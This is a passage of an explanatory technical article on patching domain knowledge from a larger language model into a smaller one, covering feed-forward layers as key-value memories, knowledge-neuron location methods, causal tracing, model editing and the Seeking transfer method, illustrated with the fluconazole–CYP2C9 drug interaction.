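# Patching domain knowledge from a large language model into a small one

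## What a knowledge patch is and how a model stores facts

A knowledge patch is a limited change to a language model that adds specified knowledge about a domain and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. The knowledge comes from a larger model, here called the donor, and the smaller model that receives it is the recipient. Papers more often call them "teacher" and "student", or "source" and "target". The two models usually belong to one family, such as Meta's Llama-2, whose members differ mainly in size.

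People want such patches because small models cost less per query but hold less knowledge. A small model can run on hardware that a hospital or a law firm owns, so confidential text never has to leave the building, but it also gets more answers wrong. *Neural Incompatibility* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two Llama-2 chat models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) scored 52.90, and the one with 7 billion scored 44.20. A patch would ideally close part of that gap without the cost of running the larger model for every query.

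A rise in the recipient's exam score would not prove that it had gained the knowledge in the patch. The score is an average over thousands of questions, and it can go up because the recipient has become better at the multiple-choice format. The average doesn't show whether the recipient gained any particular fact, so it helps to follow one fact.

### A fact to follow: fluconazole and CYP2C9

Fluconazole, an antifungal drug, inhibits CYP2C9, one of the enzymes the body uses to break down other drugs. The FDA, the US drug regulator, classifies it as a moderate inhibitor of CYP2C9, which means it raises the body's total exposure to a sensitive test drug at least twofold but less than fivefold. The fact that fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9 can be written as an association, which links a subject and a relation ("fluconazole inhibits") to an object ("CYP2C9"). The simplest test of a patch is whether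 the recipient now completes "fluconazole inhibits" with "CYP2C9".

The same FDA table also lists fluconazole as a strong inhibitor of CYP2C19 and a moderate inhibitor of CYP3A, so the test phrase has three correct endings. A patch does damage if it installs one of them by removing the other two.

That fluconazole blocks CYP2C9 matters because this enzyme clears warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. According to *Potential statin-drug interactions*, the more active of warfarin's two mirror-image forms depends on CYP2C9. When fluconazole blocks the enzyme, warfarin builds up. FDA's *Reference for examples of clinical index substrates for P450‐mediated metabolisms* gives a 2.12-fold rise in warfarin exposure with fluconazole, and the case report *Effects of changing the timing of warfarin administration in combination with fluconazole* describes the clinical result, a longer clotting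 time, in a woman with a mechanical heart valve. FDA's *Drug Development and Drug Interactions* names both drugs as reference compounds for clinical trials of the CYP2C9 pathway. To predict the rise in warfarin, a recipient model has to combine the new association with a second one, that CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin, and it may fail to do so even if it completes the original phrase perfectly.

A neighbouring fact is that terbinafine, another antifungal, strongly inhibits a different enzyme, CYP2D6. If the recipient starts to answer "CYP2C9" for terbinafine too, the patch has failed on locality, the requirement that it leave unrelated answers unchanged.

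### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A rare word such as "fluconazole" usually takes several tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector at a token's position between layers is called its hidden state, and the number of entries in that vector is the model's width.

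Each layer adds to the hidden state twice. Attention first adds information from earlier positions, so the hidden state at "inhibits" can include information about the drug named two or three tokens earlier. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with one vector for each vocabulary token, and the token whose vector matches best is the most likely next token.

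The feed-forward part holds two-thirds of the weights in each layer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts as 8*d*² weights per layer for the feed-forward part and 4*d*² for attention, where *d* is the width. Few people had studied the role of the feed-forward part at the time.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

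Geva and colleagues proposed reading the feed-forward layer as a memory. It consists of neurons, each with an input vector (its key) and an output vector (its value). For a hidden state *x*, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron *i*. The activation *f* is, in the classic case, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The dot product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the hidden state matches the key. A good match adds a large multiple of the value to the hidden state, and a bad match adds nothing.

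Two neurons are enough to store the running example and its neighbour. Take a toy model of width four. The first coordinate is large when the text is about fluconazole and the second when it is about terbinafine. The third raises the score of the token "CYP2C9" and the fourth that of "CYP2D6". (Real coordinates carry no such labels. Real models also need several tokens for an enzyme's name.)

- Neuron 1 has key (1, −1, 0, 0) and value (0, 0, 3, 0).
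- Neuron 2 has key (−1, 1, 0, 0) and value (0, 0, 0, 3).

Suppose the hidden state after "fluconazole inhibits" is (2, 0.5, 0, 0). The dot product for neuron 1 is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The dot product for neuron 2 is −1.5, which the activation turns into 0. The layer's output is 1.5 × (0, 0, 3, 0) = (0, 0, 4.5, 0), and adding it to the hidden state gives (2, 0.5, 4.5, 0). CYP2C9 now has a score of 4.5 and CYP2D6 has a score of 0. With terbinafine the hidden state is (0.5, 2, 0, 0), so neuron 2 is active instead of neuron 1 and the two scores are swapped.

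The toy model also shows how a patch can affect prompts it wasn't meant to change. If neuron 1 has the broader key (1, 0, 0, 0), which tests for fluconazole without ruling out terbinafine, the model still answers the fluconazole prompt correctly. But on the terbinafine prompt, the neuron now has an activation of 0.5 and adds 1.5 to the score for CYP2C9, the wrong enzyme. CYP2D6 still has the highest score here, but the correct answer might not in a model where its lead was smaller.

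A feed-forward layer computes such a sum as a matter of arithmetic. Llama-2 adds a second input vector per neuron, which changes the activation but keeps the sum over values. Researchers disagree about whether the neurons of a trained model store facts in anything like this tidy way.

Geva and colleagues' evidence was about patterns in text. They took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and retrieved the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. Graduate students who looked for regularities in these fragments found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface features, such as a shared last word, and those in the upper layers to topics, such as television shows for one key in layer 16. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top token matched the token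 that followed its key's strongest trigger in at most 3.5% of neurons, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would give. Layers also combine the outputs of many neurons. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

Dai and colleagues (2022) later made the stronger claim, arguing that each fact sits in two to five neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this thesis "at best, an oversimplification". They used the same search to trace a point of grammar, the difference between "this" and "these", to just two neurons, which suggests that the search finds habits of wording as readily as facts. They also tested ROME,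 a method that changes one fact by rewriting feed-forward weights. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should give consistent answers when asked what Canada's capital is and which country Rome is the capital of. Similarly, an edit about toothache should carry over to tooth pain. ROME failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

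*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) casts further doubt on this account. To find which layers a model needs to recall a fact, the researchers fed chosen layers the hidden states of a different subject at the position of the subject's name, then checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Recalling a fact took nearly six processing steps on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B, counting the embedding, and about eight in Qwen3 8B, often with unneeded layers in between. They found a second, different set of layers that also produced the answer in 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen3. They describe the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers as "simplistic and misleading". However, they found the alternative sets by intervening on the models, and cannot tell whether the models use them in normal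 operation.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's embedding came to hold all of that subject's attributes, superimposed, and the feed-forward layer only selected the attribute that the relation asked for. They then froze the feed-forward layer and wrote a new set of random facts into the embeddings alone. The frozen layer selected many of the new answers without retraining. If large models work this way, copying feed-forward neurons from a donor model would transfer the selection mechanism but not the facts. It is not yet known whether they do. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could read attributes off a subject's hidden state with a simple linear map, which fits their account but is only a correlation.

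The key-value reading is still the standard starting point. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) presents it as hypothesis "H1", and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the sum with bias terms added. Distributed and redundant storage is mostly a problem for extraction, because it makes a donor's fact harder to isolate in a few neurons and copy out. It is less of a problem for installation, because a new neuron with a well-chosen key will push the recipient towards "CYP2C9" wherever the recipient stores its older facts. Niu and colleagues' objection does apply to installation, because the new neuron may only teach the recipient to complete one phrase, without affecting its other answers about warfarin.

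### LoRA, singular value decomposition and distillation

Nearly every attempt at a transfer uses the same three techniques. *Seeking Neural Nuggets* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to move knowledge between models of different sizes through their weights, describes all three.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix. The original matrix *W* stays frozen, and the model uses *W* + *BA* in its place. If *W* is *n* × *m*, then *B* is *n* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *m*, where the rank *r* is much smaller than *n* or *m*. For example, an 11,008 × 4,096 feed-forward matrix in Llama-2 7B has about 45 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 241,664, or roughly half a percent as many. Training normally starts with *B* or *A* at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Adapters suit patching because they are separate from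 the original weights, so removing one restores the old model.

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row, and sorts them by size. The formula is $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the sizes, called singular values. Keeping only the first *r* pieces gives the closest possible rank-*r* approximation. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 0.5, the first two pieces account for 99.8% of the matrix's total squared size. The kept pieces can serve as an adapter, with the first *r* columns of $U\Sigma$ as *B* and the first *r* rows of $V^\top$ as *A*. Zhong and colleagues use this method to turn a block of donor weights into an adapter for the recipient. But a piece's size doesn't show how much it matters for one drug interaction, and a rare fact could well lie in the discarded pieces.

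Distillation, the established way to teach a small model from a large one, trains the recipient on the donor's outputs without using the donor's weights directly. In the online form, the recipient learns to match the donor's full set of probabilities for each next token, so it also learns, for instance, that CYP2C19 was a close second. The donor has to run throughout the training, which takes more compute as donors grow. In the offline form, the donor answers a list of questions once, and the recipient trains on the text. Zhong and colleagues say this takes thousands of donor runs, and they object that it misses whatever the donor's weights hold but its answers do not express. Any more sophisticated method has to perform better than distillation to be an improvement.

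### What can cross, and why weights cannot simply be copied

Parametric knowledge transfer moves knowledge through weights or internal activations instead of text, which is the fallback. Across both methods, four things can be transferred from the donor model.

| What crosses | In the running example | What the two models must share, or someone must convert |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The donor neurons that respond to fluconazole | Number of layers, width, neurons per layer, internal coordinates |
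| Activations | The donor's hidden state after "fluconazole inhibits" | Width, internal coordinates, a matching layer |
| A finished adapter | A LoRA adapter trained on drug-interaction text for the donor | Matrix shapes, internal coordinates |
| A sentence | "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" | A language |

The first row has the strictest requirements, and the Llama-2 models meet none of them. According to Tan and colleagues, the 7B chat model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, while the 13B model has 40 layers, a width of 5,120 and 13,824 neurons per layer. The 13B donor therefore has 552,960 feed-forward neurons in total and the 7B recipient has 352,256, which leaves about 200,000 donor neurons without a counterpart. The rest can't be copied directly either, because a donor key has 5,120 entries and a recipient hidden state has 4,096, and a dot product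 requires vectors of equal length.

Cutting the donor down to size gets rid of the error message and leaves a deeper problem, which the toy model shows. Suppose a recipient also has width four but happens to keep terbinafine in its first coordinate and fluconazole in its second. Copy neuron 1 across exactly. After "fluconazole inhibits" the recipient's hidden state is (0.5, 2, 0, 0), the dot product with the copied key is −1.5, and the neuron adds nothing. After "terbinafine inhibits" the hidden state is (2, 0.5, 0, 0), the neuron responds at full strength, and the recipient gets a push of 4.5 towards CYP2C9. Every number in the copy is right, and the fact it has installed is false. Two models trained separately have no reason to agree on their coordinates, so a transfer needs some map from one set to the other. Finding that map is space matching. (Papers call it alignment, which here has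 nothing to do with human values.)

Tan and colleagues tested transfer without a learned match. They took the top, bottom or random layers of the 13B model, shrank their matrices with standard methods, and added the result to the 7B model's weights. Every variant lowered the 7B model's MMLU score, and several reduced it from 44.20 to 22.95, slightly below the 25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

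## Finding where the large model holds the knowledge

To copy a fact such as "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" out of the large model, researchers must first decide which of its billions of weights to take. They have four main ways to rank them. All four start from a prompt and its correct answer, but they score different parts of the model, from single weights to whole hidden states, and the computation they need differs by orders of magnitude.

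### Weight sensitivity

Weight sensitivity estimates how much worse the donor would do if one weight were set to zero. Zhong and colleagues use it to choose which parts of the donor to transfer. They compute it from 32 sample questions per benchmark. For each question, a forward pass gives the loss *L* (here, minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer), and a backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight.

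A first-order Taylor expansion turns the slope into an estimate. It treats the loss as a straight line near the current weights, so moving a weight θ to zero changes the loss by the distance moved, −θ, times the slope:

$$L(0)\approx L(\theta)-\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

The sensitivity of weight *i* is the size of that change, summed over the *k* questions:

$$S_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L(x_j)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

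The method gives each weight a score. Adding up the scores within each layer or matrix block gives totals for ranking the layers and blocks. This takes little compute, since 32 forward and backward passes score all 13 billion weights of a Llama-2 13B donor.

In the toy model, the estimate is about fourteen times too small. For fluconazole, neuron 1's activation of 1.5 and the 3 in its value gave CYP2C9 a score of 4.5, against 0 for CYP2D6. If these are the only two tokens, CYP2C9 has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−4.5) = 0.989 and the loss is 0.011. The slope with respect to the 3 is −1.5 × (1 − 0.989) = −0.0165, so the sensitivity is 3 × 0.0165 = 0.049. Setting that weight to zero gives both enzymes a score of 0, which lowers the probability to one half and raises the loss by 0.682.

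The sensitivity score fails here because the model's predicted probability is close to 1, where the loss is almost flat. If the weight were 0.4 instead of 3, the probability would be 0.646 and the sensitivity would be 0.213, close to the true change of 0.256. The smaller weight therefore gets the higher score. This is a problem for patching because the score may rank lowest the facts that the donor predicts with the highest probability.

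The absolute value also discards the sign, so a weight that pushes against the right answer can score as high as one that supports it. And 32 questions can't cover MMLU's 57 subjects. The weights used to read the question and choose a letter affect the loss too, so a weight with a high score matters for answering such questions but may not hold a fact.

### Knowledge neurons by integrated gradients

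Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, get around the flat spot by measuring the slope along a path. They scored neurons instead of weights, in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. Their input is one fact phrased in several ways, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each feed-forward neuron at the blank, they raise the activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ in 20 steps and average the slope of *P*, the probability of the correct answer:

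$$\mathrm{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

The technique is called integrated gradients. For one neuron, the integral equals how much the answer's probability would drop if that neuron's activation were set to zero, which in the toy model is 0.989 − 0.5 = 0.489.

Dai and colleagues then keep only the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the best one. Of these, they keep the neurons that recur across most phrasings of the fact, to drop those that respond to wording. They start the cut-off at 70% of phrasings and adjust it until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. The much-quoted figure of two to five neurons therefore comes from how they set up the search, so it isn't evidence of how compactly a model stores a fact.

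Two facts with the same relation shared, on average, 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, while two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. But a 29% drop leaves most of the probability in place, so other parts of BERT must also support the fact. Niu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. When they silenced the neurons for a point of grammar, at most 5.2% of BERT's choices flipped. They also cite tests in which editing a fact's neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

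Scoring takes longer on larger models. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine phrasings, to score BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025) ran a seven-step variant on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring the output coordinates of each feed-forward layer. It took 16.14 seconds per question on an A100 graphics card, or nearly 13 hours for their 2,850 MMLU questions. They looked for the lowest scores, which mark places where new training should do the least damage, so the score can also help find where to put a patch in a recipient model.

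### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method that damages the model's input and checks which internal state repairs the answer. For the running example it works like this:

1. Run the donor on "fluconazole inhibits" and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "fluconazole". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of embeddings, so the probability of "CYP2C9" falls.
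3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved hidden state, at one token position and one layer. Record how much of the lost probability returns.

The recovered amount is the indirect effect of that hidden state, and the output is a grid with one value for each position and layer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, already predicted correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers seemed to matter most at that position, with an effect of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. The pattern was similar in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, though not for every fact. For "Windows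 Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last one.

This narrows the search only to a token position and a band of layers. Restoring the feed-forward output of a single layer had almost no effect when Meng and colleagues tried it. They had to restore the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once to get the effect. Ten layers is a quarter of Llama-2 13B, which is far too broad a range to count as a location.

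Tracing needs no gradients, but it takes many forward passes. A six-token prompt produces 240 hidden states in a 40-layer donor. Meng and colleagues used ten samples of noise per text, so tracing every state would take 2,400 passes for one fact. Tracing each of the donor's 552,960 feed-forward neurons the same way would take over five million passes.

*Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, traces single neurons, mainly in the two smallest GPT-2 models, where the computation is feasible. About 1% of neurons contributed strongly to a given fact, but facts with the same relation relied on many of the same neurons. In GPT-2 medium, the most common neuron for a relation was among those identified for about 95% of the facts with that relation, and neurons for "created by" also served "developed by". If drug facts behave like this, the top neurons for "fluconazole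 inhibits" will include some that also serve "terbinafine inhibits". A patch built from them could transfer the idea of an enzyme but little about which one, and it would put locality at risk.

### Scoring neurons in a single pass

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, score every neuron from one forward pass. Each neuron adds a vector *v* to the hidden state *h*. They compute the probability of the answer token *a* from the hidden state with and without that vector, as if no later layers remained, and take the difference in logarithms:

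$$\mathrm{Imp}(v)=\log p(a\mid h+v)-\log p(a\mid h)$$

In the toy model this gives log 0.989 − log 0.5 = 0.682, which equals the rise in loss that weight sensitivity missed. The match is exact only because the toy model has no later layers.

Using probabilities also accounts for the competing tokens. In Yu and Ananiadou's example, four tokens have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first has a probability of 3%. A neuron that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) to the scores raises that probability to 20%. So does a neuron that adds (6, 4, 4, 4), because adding an extra 3 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A method that measured only the increase in the first token's score would rate the second neuron twice as high.

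The score misses neurons that work by activating later ones. Yu and Ananiadou call these query neurons and look for them separately. They take the dot product of an earlier neuron's value with the key of a high-scoring later neuron, and a large result means the earlier neuron helps to activate the later one.

Yu and Ananiadou tested their ranking by deleting neurons. In Llama-7B, setting the ten highest-ranked feed-forward neurons for each question to zero cut the probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%, a larger drop than with neurons chosen by any of seven other single-pass scores. Deleting 200 attention neurons and 100 feed-forward neurons removed 99.6% of the probability, while deleting 300 random neurons removed 0.14%. The loss therefore depends on which neurons are deleted, but the test doesn't show whether the same 300 neurons are also used for other questions. The overlap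 in Zhou and colleagues' results suggests they might be. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their score with integrated gradients or causal tracing.

In Llama-7B's feed-forward layers, neurons with negative scores cancel nearly all of the positive scores for facts about languages. The positive scores add up to 77.4, but the scores of all neurons add up to only 2.5. The top 100 neurons alone add up to 6.4, more than twice that total, so copying only those neurons leaves out the negative ones that offset them in the large model. LaTen, Tan and colleagues' transfer method, also starts with neuron scores.

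### The path from the subject to the answer

The methods located the knowledge in different layers. Dai and colleagues found their neurons mostly in BERT's top layers, while Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects in the middle layers. The two studies used different models and also looked at different tokens. Dai and colleagues scored only neurons at the blank, where the answer appears. Causal tracing covers every position, and the surprising peak was at the subject's name. Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients on GPT-2 XL and found that they picked up local features but not this larger pattern.

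A fact may well pass through both places. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to its hidden state, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last token. Yu and Ananiadou traced a longer route, in which feed-forward neurons in the lower and middle layers help activate attention neurons in higher layers. Those neurons activate feed-forward neurons in the deep layers, which raise the probability of the answer. In the running example, the model would do some of this processing at the last piece of "fluconazole" and some at "inhibits".

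Experiments from 2025 tested the first name in the text and the last token by swapping weights, which lets the hidden states develop normally. The researchers trained a copy of a model on new facts about films, then ran the original model with the copy's weights at chosen tokens. Using the copy's weights at both positions recovered nearly all the facts the copy could recall, while using them everywhere except those positions recovered almost none. Sometimes one of the two positions was enough. Recall at the last token depended on feed-forward layers near the top and also on the attention output matrix.

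A transfer may therefore have to include more than feed-forward neurons. A deep neuron that favours "CYP2C9" has a key suited to the output of the donor's attention layers, and the recipient's attention layers may produce something different. If recall is spread over as many layers as Hochman and colleagues found, isolating a compact piece to transfer will be even harder.

### Whether the location shows where to write

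Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where ROME, their editing method, should change the weights. They reasoned that the new fact should be written into the layer that holds the old one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning fact by fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, it measured the tracing effect at a layer and how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a chosen false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at a layer should have worked better on facts with a larger tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was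 close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain and could limit what the test shows. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and with four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an artificial task in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, as tracing itself does.

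Hase and colleagues think that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could hold any fact, so the result undermines their way of choosing a layer more than their account of storage. Hase and colleagues also defend tracing as a way to see where information travels during a run, which they distinguish from where an edit would work best.

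Niu and colleagues agree with the reassessment of tracing. In their tests, the division of labour between feed-forward layers and attention was often missing, for facts as well as grammar. But they reject the broader conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to change it. They blame the narrow focus on feed-forward layers and argue that an account of the whole circuit, including attention, would do better. When they wrote, researchers had mapped such circuits for only a few small tasks, so this argument had not yet been tested broadly enough to disprove the conclusion.

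Hase and colleagues' result suggests that a fact can be installed at many different layers of a recipient. But editing can't confirm that someone has found the right donor weights to copy, because a successful edit at layer 21 doesn't show that layer 21 held the old fact. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### One fact in several sets of neurons

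Even a correct location may not be the only one. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), Chen and colleagues describe degenerate knowledge neurons, separate sets of neurons that hold the same fact. They used their own variant of integrated gradients, which *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) later found to be the most precise of the neuron-finding methods it compared. Suppose the search returns ten neurons for a fact, and two groups among them, A and B, each hold it. Silencing either group alone does little because the other still works, so removing the fact requires silencing both. A may also hold a second fact and B a third, so the groups aren't interchangeable.

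*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) turns this into a definition. Any one active set must be enough to express the fact, and the fact must disappear when all the sets are inactive.

Duplicates interfere with scoring as well as with deletion. If the toy model has a second neuron identical to neuron 1, CYP2C9 scores 9 instead of 4.5. Its probability rises to 0.9999, and the sensitivity of the original weight falls from 0.049 to less than 0.001, a factor of about ninety. Deleting one of the two neurons lowers the probability only to 0.989. Someone who scored or deleted neurons one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although either could supply the answer alone.

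Chen and colleagues begin their search with the neurons that have little effect when removed individually. Finding every set means deleting neurons in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten candidate neurons form 1,023 possible groups, and a hundred form too many to test.

### Testing a located set in the donor

A high score is therefore only a reason to test a set of neurons. Two interventions in the donor give more direct evidence. Deleting the set tests whether it is necessary for the donor to recall the fact. Restoring the set's normal activations after noise has removed the answer, as in causal tracing, tests whether they are sufficient to bring the answer back.

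| After deletion, the answer | After restoration, the answer | The set is | Consequence for a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| disappears | returns | necessary and sufficient | The best candidate for copying |
| survives | returns | sufficient only | Worth copying, though the donor holds the fact elsewhere too |
| disappears | stays wrong | necessary only | Incomplete, so other parts have to cross with it |
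| survives | stays wrong | neither | No evidence that it holds the fact |

For a patch, restoration tests matter more than deletion tests. A redundant set can still be a good one to copy, but a deletion test alone would rule it out. Deletion can also make a set seem to store a fact when it carries something that every answer needs.

Controls can catch that second mistake. Deleting the neurons identified for "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" should impair recall of that fact more than deleting an equal number of random neurons, and it should leave "terbinafine inhibits CYP2D6" intact. If the model loses both answers, the neurons probably serve the relation "inhibits" or the naming of enzymes in general. Yu and Ananiadou ran a similar comparison on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In Llama-7B, deleting the top 1% of heads for one type of knowledge cut the probability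 of those answers by 48.2%, and of unrelated answers by 8.7%. The test should also include other phrasings of the fact, since neurons that matter for only one sentence may store its wording rather than the fact.

Whether a set is sufficient also depends on the rest of the donor. When restoring a set brings back "CYP2C9", the donor's attention and later layers turn the set's output into that answer. The recipient's attention and later layers are different, so even a set that passes both tests has to be cut and converted before it can work there.

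## Cutting the large model's weights to fit the small one

Once the important donor weights have been identified by score, the most direct next step is to extract them, trim them to the recipient's size and insert them. Zhong and colleagues did this with a method later called Seeking, and concluded that knowledge held in weights can move between models of different sizes. Tan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with better controls and found that most of the evidence no longer supported that conclusion.

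### How Seeking builds an adapter from donor weights

With Llama-2 13B as the donor and 7B as the recipient, Seeking works like this:

1. Score every donor weight by its sensitivity on 32 sample questions from the benchmark.
2. Add up the scores in each layer and keep the 32 highest-scoring of the donor's 40 layers. They stay in order, so the lowest one goes to the recipient's first layer.
3. In each weight matrix of a kept layer, find the block that has the recipient's dimensions and the highest total sensitivity. For a feed-forward matrix, this means sliding an 11,008 × 4,096 window over a 13,824 × 5,120 matrix, which allows about 2.9 million positions.
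4. Apply SVD to the block and keep the first 16 pieces, as the thin matrices *B*₀ and *A*₀.
5. Start a LoRA adapter *BA* from these two matrices, add it to the recipient's matrix *W*, and subtract the same product as a constant:

$$W^{*}=W-B_0A_0+BA$$

6. Train only *B* and *A*, going three times through 1,000 examples from the benchmark's training set. In batches of 64, that makes about 48 updates.

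This process retains little of the donor model. The window keeps 64% of a feed-forward matrix, and the 16 pieces then represent that block with about 0.5% as many numbers as it contains.

Cutting can also pair one neuron's key with another neuron's value. Zhong and colleagues describe a separate window for each matrix, and a feed-forward layer has one matrix for keys and another for values. If the first window starts at neuron 1 and the second at neuron 101, the recipient's first neuron gets the key of donor neuron 1 and the value of donor neuron 101. A key that responds to "fluconazole inhibits" could then trigger a value unrelated to enzymes. Each key also loses 1,024 of its 5,120 entries.

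The subtraction in step 5 keeps the recipient from starting out damaged. When Zhong and colleagues left it out, the average score dropped noticeably. But the subtraction also cancels the donor's weights. If training changes the adapter by Δ*B* and Δ*A*, the total change to the recipient is

$$W^{*}-W=B_0\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,A_0+\Delta B\,\Delta A$$

The extracted block *B*₀*A*₀ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The donor only influences how training changes the recipient. Suppose, for example, that the recipient's weight is the single number 2 and the donor's piece is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The recipient starts at 2 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 2. If training then raises the 0.2 to 0.3, the weight becomes 2 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.3, a change of 0.3, because the increase of 0.1 is multiplied by the donor's 3.

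So even if the donor's block contained the link from fluconazole to CYP2C9, the recipient would start without it. Training would have to restore the link, and is unlikely to do so unless the 1,000 examples mention fluconazole or something close to it.

### What the first results showed

Zhong and colleagues compared Seeking with a plain LoRA adapter trained on the same examples. The table gives both methods' scores for Llama-2. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and AlpacaFarm measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

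| Test | 13B donor, untrained | 7B recipient, untrained | 7B with plain adapter | 7B with Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no worked examples | 52.10 | 41.70 | 47.77 | 49.37 |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 55.20 | 45.80 | 47.07 | 46.53 |
| GSM8K, no worked examples | 6.52 | 3.34 | 23.38 | 25.30 |
| GSM8K, eight worked examples | 27.82 | 15.54 | 21.05 | 26.31 |
| AlpacaFarm | – | – | 20.50 | 24.64 |

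Seeking beat the plain adapter on four of these five measures and averaged 34.47 across all seven scores in the study, against the adapter's 32.28. However, most of the gain over the untrained recipient came from the training. On MMLU without worked examples, the plain adapter added 6.07 points and the donor's weights added another 1.60. With five worked examples in the prompt, the donor's weights lowered the recipient's score by half a point.

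The GSM8K scores show how much of this is about format. The untrained donor solved 6.52% of the problems with no worked examples and 27.82% with eight, so it could do the maths but needed examples to give the kind of answer the test required. A recipient trained on 1,000 problems has already learned what kind of answer to give, which is how it can score 25.30% when its donor scores 6.52%.

Larger donors helped slightly more. With the original LLaMA models, the 7B recipient's average score rose from 27.00 to 28.22 with a 13B donor and to 28.63 with a 30B donor. Zhong and colleagues also tried Llama-2 70B as a donor, but its attention layers have a different layout, so they transferred only the feed-forward layers and embeddings. The MMLU score was 49.60, compared with 49.37 with the 13B donor.

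Seeking also did slightly better than distillation. In the 13B-to-7B transfer with the original LLaMA, it averaged 28.60 on four tests, while training on the donor's probabilities gave 28.17 and training on its text gave 28.12. However, all the methods used the same training data, which put distillation at a disadvantage because it can also train on the donor's answers to many more questions.

### Does the choice of donor weights matter?

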